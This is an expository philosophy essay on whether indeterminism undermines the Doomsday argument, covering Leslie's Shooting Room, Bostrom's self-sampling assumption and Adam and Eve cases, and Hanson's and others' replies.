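# The Indeterminism Objection to the Doomsday Argument

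## The Doomsday argument and the objection from an unsettled future

The Doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all humans who will ever be born. Compared with other people's, our birth rank is very low if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, and fairly ordinary if it dies out within a few centuries. Defenders of the argument conclude that our birth rank is evidence for the shorter future, and that we should think an early end more likely than the usual evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids suggests. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter had the idea in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989 and became its main defender.

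Indeterminism is the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature leave more than one future possible. According to the indeterminism objection, if this thesis is true, nothing has yet settled how many humans there will be, so there is no finished population in which our place could be surprisingly early. Leslie granted that this weakens the Doomsday argument but denied that it is a refutation. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, still listed a non-deterministic world among the things that might block a strongly pessimistic conclusion.

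### From urns to birth ranks

The Doomsday argument is usually introduced with an urn example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, imagines a Mr Simpson who faces two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, with the balls in each numbered from 1 upwards. Simpson picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. He should now be almost certain (99.999%) that he picked the small urn, because the chance of drawing a 7 was one in ten from that urn and one in a million from the other. This is a routine use of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. It multiplies the starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other.

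Now put people in place of balls. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, compares two hypotheses about the total number of humans who will ever have lived: 200 billion (a short future) and 200 trillion (a long one). Suppose that after weighing all the known threats you are optimistic, and give the short future 5% and the long future 95%. Then you take your birth rank into account. If you may treat yourself as a random draw from all humans, any particular rank up to 200 billion has a chance of 1 in 200 billion on the short future and 1 in 200 trillion on the long one. It is 1,000 times likelier on the short future. So:

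P(short future, given your rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) = 50 ÷ 50.95 ≈ 0.98

That rise from 5% to 98% is the doomsday shift.

The exact rank makes no difference so long as it is compatible with both totals. Nobody knows it precisely, but Bostrom and others writing around 2000 put it at 60 billion. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births up to 2022, using assumed birth rates and very rough population figures. There are no demographic data for more than 99% of human existence, and on the Bureau's numbers nearly half of all births came before the year 1. Both ranks are below 200 billion, so both give the same factor of 1,000. The newer count does shorten the future under the smaller total, leaving 83 billion births to come instead of 140 billion. At the roughly 135 million births a year that the Bureau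 projects, that is about 600 years instead of a little over 1,000.

The 98% is specific to the example and should not be read as a forecast. Leslie always insisted that the argument only shifts probabilities, so someone who began by giving the short future one chance in a million would end at about one in a thousand. Considering only two hypotheses also makes the result look stronger. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, spreads the initial probability evenly over every total up to an enormous ceiling, and finds that after the update the probability of each total is inversely proportional to its size. A total of exactly 100 billion is then 1,000 times likelier than a total of exactly 100 trillion, but only about as likely as a total somewhere between 100 trillion and 100 trillion plus 1,000, and there are a great many such large totals. Whatever the starting probabilities, the update still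 makes small totals more likely relative to large ones, and the indeterminism objection is meant to stop that shift.

### The self-sampling assumption

Simpson drew a ball at random, but nobody drew us that way, so applying the same reasoning to people requires another premise. Bostrom named this premise the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers called your reference class, which includes all its past, present and future members.

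SSA is a rule about what to believe and does not require an actual lottery of souls. Bostrom supports it with cases where no lottery took place. In one, the whole world is a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. This holds whether the guards assigned the cells by lot or the laws of physics determined which cell each prisoner would occupy, provided the prisoners cannot work out where they are from how the cells were assigned.

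We do know roughly where we are in the order of births, but another of Bostrom's cases suggests that the rule still applies once you find out. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it creates ninety-nine more people in cells 2 to 100. Some time after the toss you wake in a cell, think heads and tails equally likely, and then discover that you are in cell 1. You were certain to be there on tails but had only a one in a hundred chance on heads, so you should now be about 99% confident of tails. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, gives a more general reason for the same conclusion. Suppose you had forgotten your birth rank. Since learning that it was above 200 billion would prove the long-future hypothesis, learning that it was below must count at least a little against that hypothesis, or your beliefs would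 be incoherent.

What SSA implies also depends on the choice of reference class. The class cannot include oak trees, since nobody could have turned out to be an oak, and Bostrom argues that it cannot consist of everyone born on or after your own birthday, since you were guaranteed to come first in that group. These limits leave many possible classes, and Leslie thought you could draw the boundary more or less where you liked, depending on whose survival interested you.

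The other is the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existing at all is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Anyone who accepts it starts by favouring the long future by a factor of 1,000, because that future contains 1,000 times as many people. The birth rank then favours the short future by the same factor, so the probability returns to 5%. Dennis Dieks noticed this cancellation in 1992. Leslie rejected SIA, as do many others, so it is useful to have an objection that challenges the urn analogy without relying on SIA.

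### Names added after the draw

In its simplest form, the objection is that someone may still add names to the urn after the draw. In a 1993 reply to his critic William Eckhardt in *Mind*, Leslie stated it as the claim that the number of names in the urn "has not yet been firmly settled because the world is indeterministic". Eckhardt's own concern was the draw, and in a 1997 paper he asked how anyone selecting a random rank could "give the appropriate weight to unborn members of the population". In *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (2009), Franceschi quotes both men and turns Eckhardt's question into two experiments.

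In the synchronic urn, all the balls go in together. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts in 10 numbered balls if it lands tails or 1,000 if it lands heads. You then draw ball 5. The chance of drawing it was 1 in 10 on tails and 1 in 1,000 on heads, so the probability that there are only 10 balls rises from 50% to 99%.

In the diachronic urn, the balls may go in at two different times. Someone tosses the coin and puts in 10 balls however it lands. You draw ball 5. Another 990 balls are then added only if the coin fell heads. You had a 1 in 10 chance of drawing ball 5 either way, because the urn held 10 balls when you drew. The draw is therefore no evidence about the final number, and the probability of heads stays at 50%. Franceschi sees no objective ground for preferring one urn to the other as a model of the human case, and gives them equal weight.

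In the diachronic urn, the coin lands before the draw, so by the time you hold ball 5 it is already settled whether 990 more balls will arrive or none will. There is still no shift, so an unsettled total cannot be the reason for its absence. The shift is missing because balls 11 to 1,000 were not there for you to draw.

*Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a critical essay on Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, describes an urn of 10 or 100 balls in which any balls numbered above 10 are heavier and sink to the bottom, out of reach. Drawing ball 3 is then no evidence about the total, even though the total is fixed and every ball is in the urn from the start.

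Franceschi nonetheless considers the diachronic urn the right model of Leslie's indeterministic world, because nobody knows the final number at the time of the draw. But nobody knows it in the synchronic urn either. The complaint that late people could not have been drawn is separate from the complaint that their number is not yet fixed.

An earlier version of the same paper, *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi 2002), describes a machine that begins to eject balls in numerical order before a coin toss has decided whether the urn will finally hold 10 balls or 1,000. A random process determines at which ball the machine stops. Franceschi concludes that the last ball ejected still favours a total of 10, although the total was not fixed when the process began. That is right if the machine is still running when the coin lands. If the toss comes just before ball 3, the chance of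 stopping at ball 5 is 1 in 8 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1 in 998 if it holds 1,000. But if the machine had stopped at ball 2, before the toss, that result would have been equally likely with either total, so it would not favour either one. If whatever settles the size of the human population is still ahead of us, our position looks more like that of someone holding ball 2. Franceschi conceded that his machine did not cover every kind of indeterminism.

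One can also move the toss in the diachronic urn case to after the draw, so that the total is not yet fixed when ball 5 comes out. The probability of drawing ball 5 is still 1 in 10 either way. The late balls already could not be drawn, so leaving their number to chance does not weaken the argument any further. Anyone who thinks indeterminism in particular undermines the argument must therefore explain why you could not have been one of the people whose existence is unsettled.

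Defenders of the argument deny that people born late are unavailable for sampling. In 1998 a correspondent on a mailing list asked how we can tell an urn of ten balls from an urn of ten that will later receive millions more. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, answered that this was the wrong analogy. SSA asks you to treat yourself as a sample from everyone who will ever have lived, so the right analogy is an urn that already holds every ball it will ever contain, and ignorance of your place in time is no different from ignorance of your place in space. He added that the correspondent's objection was not the one Leslie had discussed as indeterminism. This is a fair reply to Eckhardt's question, but it assumes that there is such a thing as every ball the urn will ever contain.

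### Ignorance, indeterminism and an open future

Whether there is such a thing depends on what "not yet settled" means, and the debate often runs three ideas together under that phrase.

In the weakest sense, the future is unsettled because we do not know how many humans there will be. This is no objection to the Doomsday argument, which requires such ignorance, since people who knew the total would have no use for their birth rank. Schwarz describes a case in which ignorance is the only source of uncertainty. We have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and secure our survival for millions of years if it is odd, but we have not been able to measure the digit. SSA and our early birth rank together imply that the digit is almost certainly even. Schwarz finds that unreasonable, as many people will, but indeterminism cannot be the reason,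 because the digit is not a matter of chance.

If the laws of nature are indeterministic, even complete knowledge of the present would not be enough to calculate the total number of humans. The total depends partly on objective chance, meaning a probability that belongs to the world itself, like that of a radioactive decay, and not to our ignorance. There could still be a fact about the total. On what Torre, in *The Open Future*, calls the block theory, future events exist just as present ones do and all belong to a single future. A block theorist can accept that the laws are indeterministic and still hold that the number of humans is definite. Torre also points out that if the laws are indeterministic, the present state of the world is compatible with more than one past. Few people would infer from this that the number of ancient Romans is unsettled.

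The strongest idea is an open future, on which there is not yet a fact about which possible future will come about. One version that Torre describes has many equally real future branches, and counts a statement about the future as true only if it holds on every branch. "There will be 200 trillion humans" would then be neither true nor false today. Denying that future things exist does not by itself make the future open in this sense, since someone who thinks that only the present exists can consistently hold that statements about tomorrow are already true or false. Philosophers have argued over such statements since Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, some logicians hold that none of them is true, while others find that unacceptable.

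Leslie's 1993 sentence can be read in either of the last two ways. If "not yet firmly settled" means only that the present and the laws do not fix the total, then the claim follows from indeterminism, but there is still a definite population for SSA to apply to. If it means that there is no fact about the total, then "all the observers who will ever exist" does not refer to a definite group, and it is hard to see what we are supposed to be a random sample of. This second reading raises a much more serious problem for the argument, but it depends on a view about time that indeterministic physics does not imply.

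## Leslie's view: the argument is weakened but survives

Leslie's later wording suggests, but does not quite commit him to, the view that there is no fact about the total. Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, wrote that an indeterministic world lacks a "suitably guaranteed 'fact of the matter'" about the total. A block theorist could agree, because a fact about the future can exist without anything in the present guaranteeing it. Whatever he meant, Leslie thought that indeterminism significantly weakened the Doomsday argument, and he continued to say so for about fifteen years while defending it.

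According to Franceschi, Leslie called indeterminism a "potentially much stronger objection" in his 1993 reply to Eckhardt and accepted that an unsettled total would weaken the argument considerably. His reasons are clearest in a story he told in *The End of the World* (1996) and returned to in the preface to the 1998 paperback.

### The Shooting Room

An executioner calls people into a room in groups, each ten times larger than the one before, and throws two dice for each group. If he throws a double six, he shoots everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise the group leaves unharmed and he calls the next one, made up entirely of new people.

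Suppose the first group has ten people. If the first throw is a double six, all ten die. If the game ends on the second throw, 100 of the 110 people who entered die, or 91%. If it ends on the third, 1,000 of 1,110 die, or just over 90%. However long the game lasts, at least 90% of those who enter the room are shot. Yet each group faces only one throw of two ordinary dice, with a 1 in 36 chance of a double six. The puzzle is whether you should expect to die if the executioner has just called you in.

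The two figures are consistent. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, explain that the proportion of people who die will match the risk each of them runs only if the deaths are independent of one another and the stopping point does not depend on the results. In the Shooting Room, everyone in a group shares one throw, and a fatal throw ends the game when the largest group so far is inside. They note that drug trials have the same problem when doctors continue the treatments that seem to help and halt those that do not.

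The story also needs an unlimited supply of people, a room that can grow without limit and an immortal executioner. On average it takes 36 throws to get a double six, and the thirty-sixth group would contain 10³⁶ people. A game limited to the Earth's present population would probably run out of people before anyone died, so nobody could promise in advance that 90% of the players would be shot.

Leslie wanted the story because human history somewhat resembles it. *The end is nigh* (Leslie 1996), an article announcing the book, points out that population has grown so fast that roughly one in ten of all humans ever born is alive now. If humanity died out soon, the disaster would catch an unusually large share of everyone who had ever lived, as the double six does in the Shooting Room. Both cases therefore raise a similar question about whether to judge your risk by the share of people who meet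 the disaster or by the chance of the disaster itself, which give very different answers.

### Two kinds of dice

Bostrom, citing a page of the book, reports that Leslie thought doomsday reasoning works in the Shooting Room if the dice are deterministic and fails if they are radically indeterministic.

Suppose the state of the world before the game begins already fixes the result of every throw. Then it also fixes how many groups there will be and who will be in the last one. Someone who knew enough could list everyone who will ever enter, and at least nine in ten of the people on the list would be shot. You are on that list but do not know where. This is much like drawing a ball from an urn whose contents are already fixed, so you should expect to die. The 1 in 36 figure only measures your ignorance of how the dice will fall, and the make-up of the list seems to give you further evidence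 about how they will fall.

Now suppose that each throw depends on a quantum event that nothing beforehand determines. While you wait for the throw, nobody could write the list, however much they knew about the present, because whether anyone enters after you depends on an event that has not happened. On Bostrom's reconstruction, Leslie held that the probabilities are then exactly those given by quantum mechanics, and that doomsday reasoning cannot be used to adjust them. On this view, your risk is 1 in 36, and the thought that most entrants die should not frighten you.

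This is a large concession. In *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, a message to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) called the case an explicit counterexample to the Doomsday argument, because it describes things a person could know that would make the argument irrelevant to them. He added that Leslie openly acknowledged this. Leslie's defence was that nobody has told us the odds of human extinction the way the executioner tells his victims about the dice.

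Leslie's answer for deterministic dice is harder to defend than it looks. Bartha and Hitchcock imagine George, who has just entered the room, and his mother Tracy, who hears that he was called in and that the game is over. George should put his risk of death at 1 in 36. Tracy knows that about 90% of the entrants died and has no idea which group her son was in, so 90% seems right for her. But both were already certain that the game would end eventually, and learning something you were already certain of should not change your other beliefs.

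Bartha and Hitchcock point out that Tracy can reach 90% only if she thinks George equally likely to have had any place in the queue. Ordinary probability theory rules this out, because the queue is infinitely long and equal probabilities for infinitely many places would add up to zero or infinity, not one. Tracy's probabilities therefore have to favour the early places. Bartha and Hitchcock prove that, however she distributes them, this bias is exactly enough to bring her estimate back to 1 in 36.

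They also show what happens if probabilities can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. George can then be equally likely to have any place, and Tracy's 90% becomes legitimate. But learning only that the executioner called George makes it very likely that the game goes on for ever. The probability that it ends falls from 1 to 5/162, or about 3%. Tracy therefore has important evidence that George lacks, because she has heard that the game ended. His risk is 90% of 5/162, which is 1/36 again.

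None of this depends on whether the dice are deterministic, because the proof requires only that George and Tracy treat the throws as independent of his place in the queue. Whichever kind of probability one uses, a person who is still in the room and knows how the game works should conclude that the probability of death is 1 in 36. If that is right, Leslie's answer is correct for indeterministic dice, but he would need a further reason to expect death when the dice are deterministic.

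The main subject of Leslie's 1997 paper was a related puzzle about whether people can rightly hold different probabilities. He imagined observers divided at random into a large group and a small one, with nobody knowing who was in which group. He argued that you can have strong grounds for thinking that you are in the large group while recognising that everyone in the other group has equally strong grounds for thinking that theirs is the large one. Bostrom (1999), in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, replied that the thought experiment is fallacious and relies on an ambiguity between the sense of a phrase and what it refers to. Their disagreement does not affect what Leslie grants about indeterminism in the 1997 paper.

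### A long future that is "as good as determined"

The real world is probably not much like either version of the Shooting Room. Some of what matters to human survival may depend on future chance events, and some may already be practically certain. Leslie said that in this middle case the Doomsday argument "can caution us against believing" that a long future for humankind is as good as determined, meaning so nearly settled that the remaining chance events are most unlikely to alter it.

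The idea is stronger than it may sound, because indeterministic laws do not leave everything equally open. Each atom in a lump of radium decays at random, yet the fraction left after a thousand years can be predicted very precisely. Other facts that bear on our survival may not involve chance at all. One danger Leslie listed in 1996 was that a field filling all of space might be trapped in its present state, like a ball in a hollow, and that a future particle accelerator might knock it out, creating a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Whether anyone builds that accelerator may be a matter of chance, but whether the field is trapped in this way is a fixed fact about physics. Leslie also worried about runaway warming, in which heat releases methane from land and seabed and the methane causes more warming. If such a process can start at all, there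 may be a point after which chance has very little effect on the result.

An optimist might be confident that humans will fill the galaxy, thinking that the dangers are small or that our descendants will be too clever and too widely scattered to be wiped out. This optimist believes that a long future is as good as determined. That belief is about how things stand now, so it can be true or false today even if there is not yet any fact about the exact number of humans. If it is true, we are almost certainly among the very first humans. Our birth rank therefore seems able to count against it, much as drawing ball 7 counted against the urn with a million balls. The optimist cannot avoid this by pointing out that the world is indeterministic, since on their own view the remaining chance events will hardly ever make a difference.

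Indeterminism does help someone who thinks our survival really depends on chance events still to come, and who knows the odds. They can rely on those odds and ignore their birth rank, like the person facing quantum dice. But this defense weakens as the odds of a long future improve. An optimist who goes from thinking a long future likely to thinking it practically guaranteed loses the uncertainty that protected them from the Doomsday argument. I think this is the most persuasive part of Leslie's position, and it does not require him to show that the world is deterministic.

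Only a modest conclusion follows from it, though. A person who stops believing that a long future is practically guaranteed need not start believing in early extinction. They may decide instead that the outcome is still open, with good odds of a long future. The urn example had only two possibilities, so any probability the large urn lost went to the small one. Here the lost probability can go to a third possibility, that the outcome is not yet settled.

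### How far the shift shrinks

Leslie's two answers about the dice imply that the doomsday shift has its full size in a deterministic world and disappears in a radically indeterministic one. He gave no rule for the cases in between, which by his own account include our world. Describing this intermediate position in 1998, Bostrom wrote, "Don't ask me to explain how this compromise-idea could be coherent!" Hanson complained that Leslie offered no exact Bayesian calculations and excused this by treating the issue as one that Bayesian reasoning could not model. But Hanson thought Leslie was probably right that the argument may have some force given how little we know.

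One reason for doubt is that facts do not come in degrees. If the argument requires a fact about the total number of humans, that fact either exists or does not, and it is hard to see how it could partly exist and so support a smaller shift in probability. Leslie has a fair reply. The claim that a long future is as good as determined is about the present, so it is either true or false, and only the chances it describes come in degrees.

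Leslie must still say how large the shift is. The obvious method under SSA is to work out, for each hypothesis about the present, how probable your birth rank would be on each possible total, and average the results according to the chances. But Leslie cannot use this method, because it revises the chances themselves as well as the probabilities of hypotheses about the present. With the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion used earlier, it would turn a known one-in-ten chance of the short future into a probability of 99%. Leslie refused to make that kind of revision in the Shooting Room with quantum dice.

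Leslie's view also has a problem with timing. Suppose a single quantum event next Tuesday will decide whether humanity dies out within a few centuries or lasts for millions of years, and you know the chance of each. On Leslie's view, you should trust the known chance on Monday. By Wednesday the event has happened, but you don't know the result. There is now a fact about which future we will have, so the doomsday shift should apply, and you should become far more pessimistic, even though all you have learned since Monday is that two days have passed. Leslie could accept this consequence, but it is strange, and a rule for intermediate cases would have to specify how the pessimism grows as events settle more of the future.

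Leslie seems to have made the adjustment by judgement. In *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, a critical notice of the book, the philosopher Quentin Smith (1998) reports that Leslie privately gave indeterminism as his reason for not putting the risk of doom above 30%. Smith records no calculation behind the figure.

### Leslie's later writings

By the end of the 1990s Leslie no longer treated indeterminism as merely possible. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) called the world "probably indeterministic" and recommended a weakened form of the argument that allows for this. He wrote that people who accept even this weakened form will raise their estimates of the threats to humankind and become more reluctant to believe that humans will survive for very long. He still thought we might well have a good chance of getting through the next five centuries.

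Leslie had his own reason to want the objection to work when he wrote his 2008 paper on afterlives, because he had recently published a book defending several kinds of immortality, including an infinitely long afterlife. If your experiences will go on forever, your present ones come extraordinarily early in the series, and reasoning like Carter's seems to count against such an afterlife. Besides appealing to indeterminism, Leslie suggested that such reasoning may break down when the series is infinite. In a note he referred readers to the Shooting Room passages in *The End of the World* and its paperback preface, so he evidently still thought that the story made the point.

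The abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie 2010), published two years later, does not mention indeterminism. Leslie concedes there that how to apply Carter's principle is "controversial", but adds that we can apparently "safely conclude" that humanity's chances of colonizing the galaxy "cannot be high". Taken literally, this goes beyond what he claimed in 1997. Suppose someone believes that colonization depends on future chance events and has an 80% chance of happening. The 1997 warning would not apply to them, because they do not think colonization is as good as determined, but if the 2010 conclusion is right, they are wrong.

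Leslie had not necessarily changed his mind. His 1996 article announcing the book also explained the argument without mentioning indeterminism, although the book discussed it at some length. He may have left the qualification out for brevity. Still, if he meant the 2010 conclusion to hold in an indeterministic world, he needed an argument that the objective chance of colonization is itself low, and the Shooting Room does not provide one.

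## Bostrom and Hanson: determinism is beside the point

If Leslie is right, the strength of the Doomsday argument depends partly on whether the world is deterministic. Bostrom and Hanson both denied that it does, although they disagreed about much else, including what a person should believe when the odds are known.

In August 1998 Hanson told Bostrom on a mailing list that he "couldn't make any sense of" Leslie's discussions of determinism. Bostrom replied that he had difficulty with them too. He thought he now knew what Leslie meant but was "highly unconvinced" that Leslie was right. Two years earlier, in his first paper on the subject, Bostrom had mentioned Leslie's view but chosen not to discuss it.

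Bostrom's published reply to Leslie is a footnote in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. He disagrees with Leslie's view that determinism is relevant to "the applicability of SSA", but gives no argument. He adds that we can in any case judge SSA by asking what it would imply if we knew that the world was deterministic. A nearly identical note appears in his 2001 paper, where he also reports, without naming anyone, that other defenders of the Doomsday argument disagree with Leslie on this point.

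### Why ignorance might be enough

One can reconstruct a fuller argument from Bostrom's other writing on SSA. The rule governs credence. To use it, you need some candidate totals, a credence in each, and doubt about which is correct. People in an indeterministic world have all of these. Indeterminism gives them an extra reason for doubt, but the calculation uses only their credences, not the reasons behind them.

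This fits Bostrom's remark that "subjective uncertainty" guides the dungeon prisoners' estimates. If SSA can apply without a real lottery, it is not obvious why the total number of humans must already be settled.

Leslie's view seemed to require people to become suddenly more pessimistic after a decisive quantum event, even if they didn't know its result. The reconstruction avoids this because people should be equally pessimistic before and after the event. But they must then apply the doomsday shift beforehand too, when everyone knows the chances, and many people will find this harder to accept than the sudden change.

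Leslie could also point out that in Bostrom's main supporting cases, the size of the population is already settled. All hundred prisoners are already in the dungeon. When the machine creates either one person or a hundred, you wake after the coin toss. You could accept SSA in both cases and still doubt that it applies before the coin is tossed. Bostrom's story about Adam and Eve is a better test, because the decisive event has not yet happened.

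### Eve and the serpent

Adam and Eve are the only two people so far. They know that if Eve has a child, they will be expelled from Eden and have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because their being the first two people would be an extraordinary coincidence if billions followed, but no surprise if they were the only people ever to live. The serpent concludes that the risk of pregnancy is below one in a billion.

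Given SSA, the serpent is right. Suppose that ordinary evidence makes pregnancy about 50% likely, and that a child would lead to more than two billion people in all. The probability of being among the first two is then 1 if there is no child and less than one in a billion if there is. Since the starting odds are even:

P(child, given their early place) < (0.5 × 0.000000001) ÷ 0.5 = one in a billion

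Better evidence about the chance of pregnancy barely changes the result. Bostrom lets Eve have plentiful statistics, perhaps from a population of lobotomized humans who do not count as observers. If those statistics put the probability of pregnancy at 99%, SSA would still lower it to about one in ten million.

Leslie told Bostrom privately that he did not accept this. He said Eve should take the risk seriously because the world is indeterministic, and reasoning from SSA works smoothly only if the relevant parts of the future are at least as good as determined. Bostrom replies by supposing that the couple know their world is deterministic. Leslie's objection then no longer applies, and the absurd advice follows again.

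That answer shows that indeterminism cannot save SSA from the counterexample in every world, but not that determinism is irrelevant. Leslie could accept the serpent's reasoning in a deterministic Eden, much as he told people facing deterministic dice to expect death. But he would then have to accept, very implausibly, that two Eves with the same bodies, the same statistics and the same night ahead of them should expect different things because physicists have told them different things about the laws of nature. The Eve told that the laws are indeterministic should think pregnancy about as likely as not, while the Eve told that they are deterministic should dismiss it as a one-in-a-billion risk.

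Another version of the story causes Leslie more trouble, although Bostrom does not use it against him. One morning Adam shuffles a deck of cards. Later Eve, who has not seen the deck, decides that the top card should turn out to be the queen of spades. She and Adam firmly intend to have a child unless it is. If they are sure to carry out this plan, and having a child would lead to billions of descendants, SSA implies that they should be almost certain that the queen is on top. The probability that another card is on top falls from 51 in 52 to about 1 in 20 million.

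In this case, the card has been on top of the deck since Adam stopped shuffling, so the decisive fact is already settled. Given the couple's intention and a reliable way of having a child, the size of the human population is practically determined, and Leslie accepted that the reasoning works under that condition. So if he finds the conclusion absurd, he cannot blame indeterminism. He must accept that Eve can be confident about the card, or find some other fault in SSA.

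Bostrom does not think such cases refute SSA. In a third version, Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. He then expects a deer to appear, though the ordinary probability is one in ten thousand. Bostrom argues that Adam would have good reason to expect the deer but would be wrong. We can tell that the plan would have failed because we know, as Adam does not, that many people were born after him. Any probabilistic rule misleads people in very unusual positions, such as being one of the first two humans. Even so, Bostrom calls the advice to Adam and Eve deeply counterintuitive, and takes it as a reason to look for something better than applying SSA with a reference class of all observers.

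### Known odds in a game that must stop

Hanson attacked Leslie's view using the Shooting Room, in which an executioner brings in ever larger groups until he throws a double six. In December 1996, other members of a mailing list had just persuaded him that someone in the room should put the risk of death at 1 in 36. He agreed with Leslie that doomsday reasoning fails there, but thought Leslie had misunderstood why, and called the appeal to "non-determinism" "just sloppy thinking". He thought the answer depended on what the players know. They know the rules and the odds, which are the same whatever causes the dice to land as they do.

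A small version of the game makes the point easier to check. Suppose there are at most three groups, of 1, 10 and 100 people. If nobody throws a double six for the third group, those people leave unharmed and the game ends. Over 46,656 games (36 × 36 × 36), the average results would be:

| How the game ends | Games | People who enter | People shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Double six for the group of 1 | 1,296 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
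| Double six for the group of 10 | 1,260 | 13,860 | 12,600 |
| Double six for the group of 100 | 1,225 | 135,975 | 122,500 |
| No double six | 42,875 | 4,759,125 | 0 |
| All games | 46,656 | 4,910,256 | 136,396 |

The number of people shot is exactly 1/36 of the number who enter. Among people whose game ends in a double six, about 90% are shot, but about 97% of all entrants are in games where nobody is shot. To raise your estimate of being shot from 1/36 to 90%, you would have to learn that your game ends in a double six, which you don't know while you are still waiting for the throw.

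Now suppose the executioner throws all the dice the night before and seals the results in an envelope. The number of groups is already settled when the first person walks in, but the table is the same, and so is the risk to someone who cannot see inside the envelope. Replacing the dice with a quantum device that has the same odds would not change either the table or the risk.

Dividing deaths by entrants to get your risk assumes that the executioner picks players from a fixed pool, in an order unrelated to the throws. You might then never have been called, so being called is evidence that many people were. Bartha and Hitchcock mention an exception that they consider particularly relevant to the Doomsday argument, in which an executioner who has thrown the dice in advance arranges the order so that George is certain to take part.

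If this executioner gives George a random place among those who will enter, George's risk in the small game is 7.6%. To get this figure, he averages the share of players who die in each possible ending, weighting each ending by its probability and giving no extra weight to games with more players. In the unlimited game, the same method gives at least 90%. SSA without SIA treats each of us much like this George, because it does not count our existence as evidence that many people exist.

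Leslie could find some support in the fact that an executioner with quantum dice could not give George a random place among all the players, since he would not know how many there would be. But Bostrom would reply that SSA does not require anyone to assign the places. Hanson's reasoning therefore will not persuade someone who accepts SSA, rejects SIA and thinks of the players as the only people who will ever exist. But it does show that a person can have a 1 in 36 risk when the outcome is already fixed, which refutes Leslie's claim that fixed dice should make the players expect to die.

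The unlimited game is harder to analyse because the average number of players is infinite. Each group is ten times larger than the one before and only slightly less likely to be called, so it adds about 9.7 times as much to the average. Expected deaths divided by expected entrants is then infinity divided by infinity. McCutcheon (2018), in *Unbounded expectations and the Shooting Room*, argues that the infinite average causes the paradox, which does not arise when the average is finite. He thinks the unlimited version is unlikely to have a straightforward solution.

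Bartha and Hitchcock, who do offer a solution, also reject Leslie's appeal to determinism. They take him to reason that if the dice are deterministic, the game is determined to end, so George should expect to be among the 90%. They agree that George should put his risk at 90% if he believes the game will end. But determinism does not imply that it will, because an endless run of safe throws could be determined just as well as a double six.

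### Are future people already part of reality?

Leslie can still reply, with good reason, that ignorance requires a fact to be ignorant of. Someone who has not looked at Adam's top card does not know which card it is, but there is a card. If there is no fact yet about how many people there will be, then "a random member of all who will ever live" does not pick out anyone. Bostrom came close to this worry in 1999, when he asked whether the reference class includes people who will in fact be born although the laws of physics have not yet determined that they will exist. He left the question open. He also worded it as if there is a fact about who will be born, whereas Leslie's reply depends on there being no such fact.

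According to the block theory, also called eternalism, future people are as real as past ones. Someone who accepts this view can therefore apply SSA to a complete population even if the laws are indeterministic, and can reject Leslie's rejoinder.

The answer is less straightforward for someone who thinks the future is open, but such a person can still have credences about how things will turn out. You can think there is no fact yet about who will win tomorrow's lottery and still reasonably give your ticket a one-in-a-million chance. Each possible history contains a definite number of people, so you can still use SSA to work out how probable your birth rank would be on each one. "All who will ever live" has to refer to a group within each possible history, and it can do that even if it refers to no group today.

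The calculation is possible, but the reason for doing it is weaker. A prisoner in the dungeon could be in any of the hundred cells because someone is in each of them. But if the future is open, there is nobody in the year 5000 you could have been, so you might reasonably refuse to reason as if you had been drawn from a group that included people living then.

In *Look at the time!*, the philosopher David Builes shows how a view about time can affect this kind of reasoning. He imagines a universe that will only ever contain two people, who live at different times in identical rooms. You are one of them and do not know which. If eternalism is true, you should think each room equally likely. On the growing block theory, the past and present exist but the future does not, so the second person might not exist yet and you should lean towards the earlier room. If you are 20% confident that the second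 person does not exist yet, your credence that you are in the earlier room should be 60%.

An early position is therefore less surprising on the growing block theory, which suggests that our birth rank should count for less against a long future. If we also knew that we were living at the growing edge, our rank would count for nothing, because we would be among the latest people in existence however many came afterwards. But it is hard to know that we are at the edge. Builes quotes the philosopher Theodore Sider, who points out that George Washington, in 1776, believes that 1776 is the present as firmly as we believe that our own time is. If reality has grown to include our time, Washington is wrong, though his evidence is no worse than ours.

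These considerations are separate from determinism. Reality could grow even in a deterministic world, where the next person is certain to be born but does not exist yet. Leslie's rejoinder is strongest as an argument about which people exist, and it would be clearer without the dice.

### Bostrom's own objection

Bostrom thought that the Doomsday argument failed to establish its conclusion, and that its weakness was the choice of reference class. In 1996 he had already called this choice "the problem" in assessing the argument. In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), he proposed a modified version of SSA meant to keep the rule's scientific uses without leading to the Doomsday argument.

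Eden shows the effect of changing the reference class. If Eve's class includes her possible descendants, being among the first two is strong evidence that she will have none. If it includes only Adam and herself, she was certain to be among the first two whether or not she conceives, so the probability of pregnancy stays at 50%. This reasoning also holds in a deterministic Eden, where Leslie's defence does not apply.

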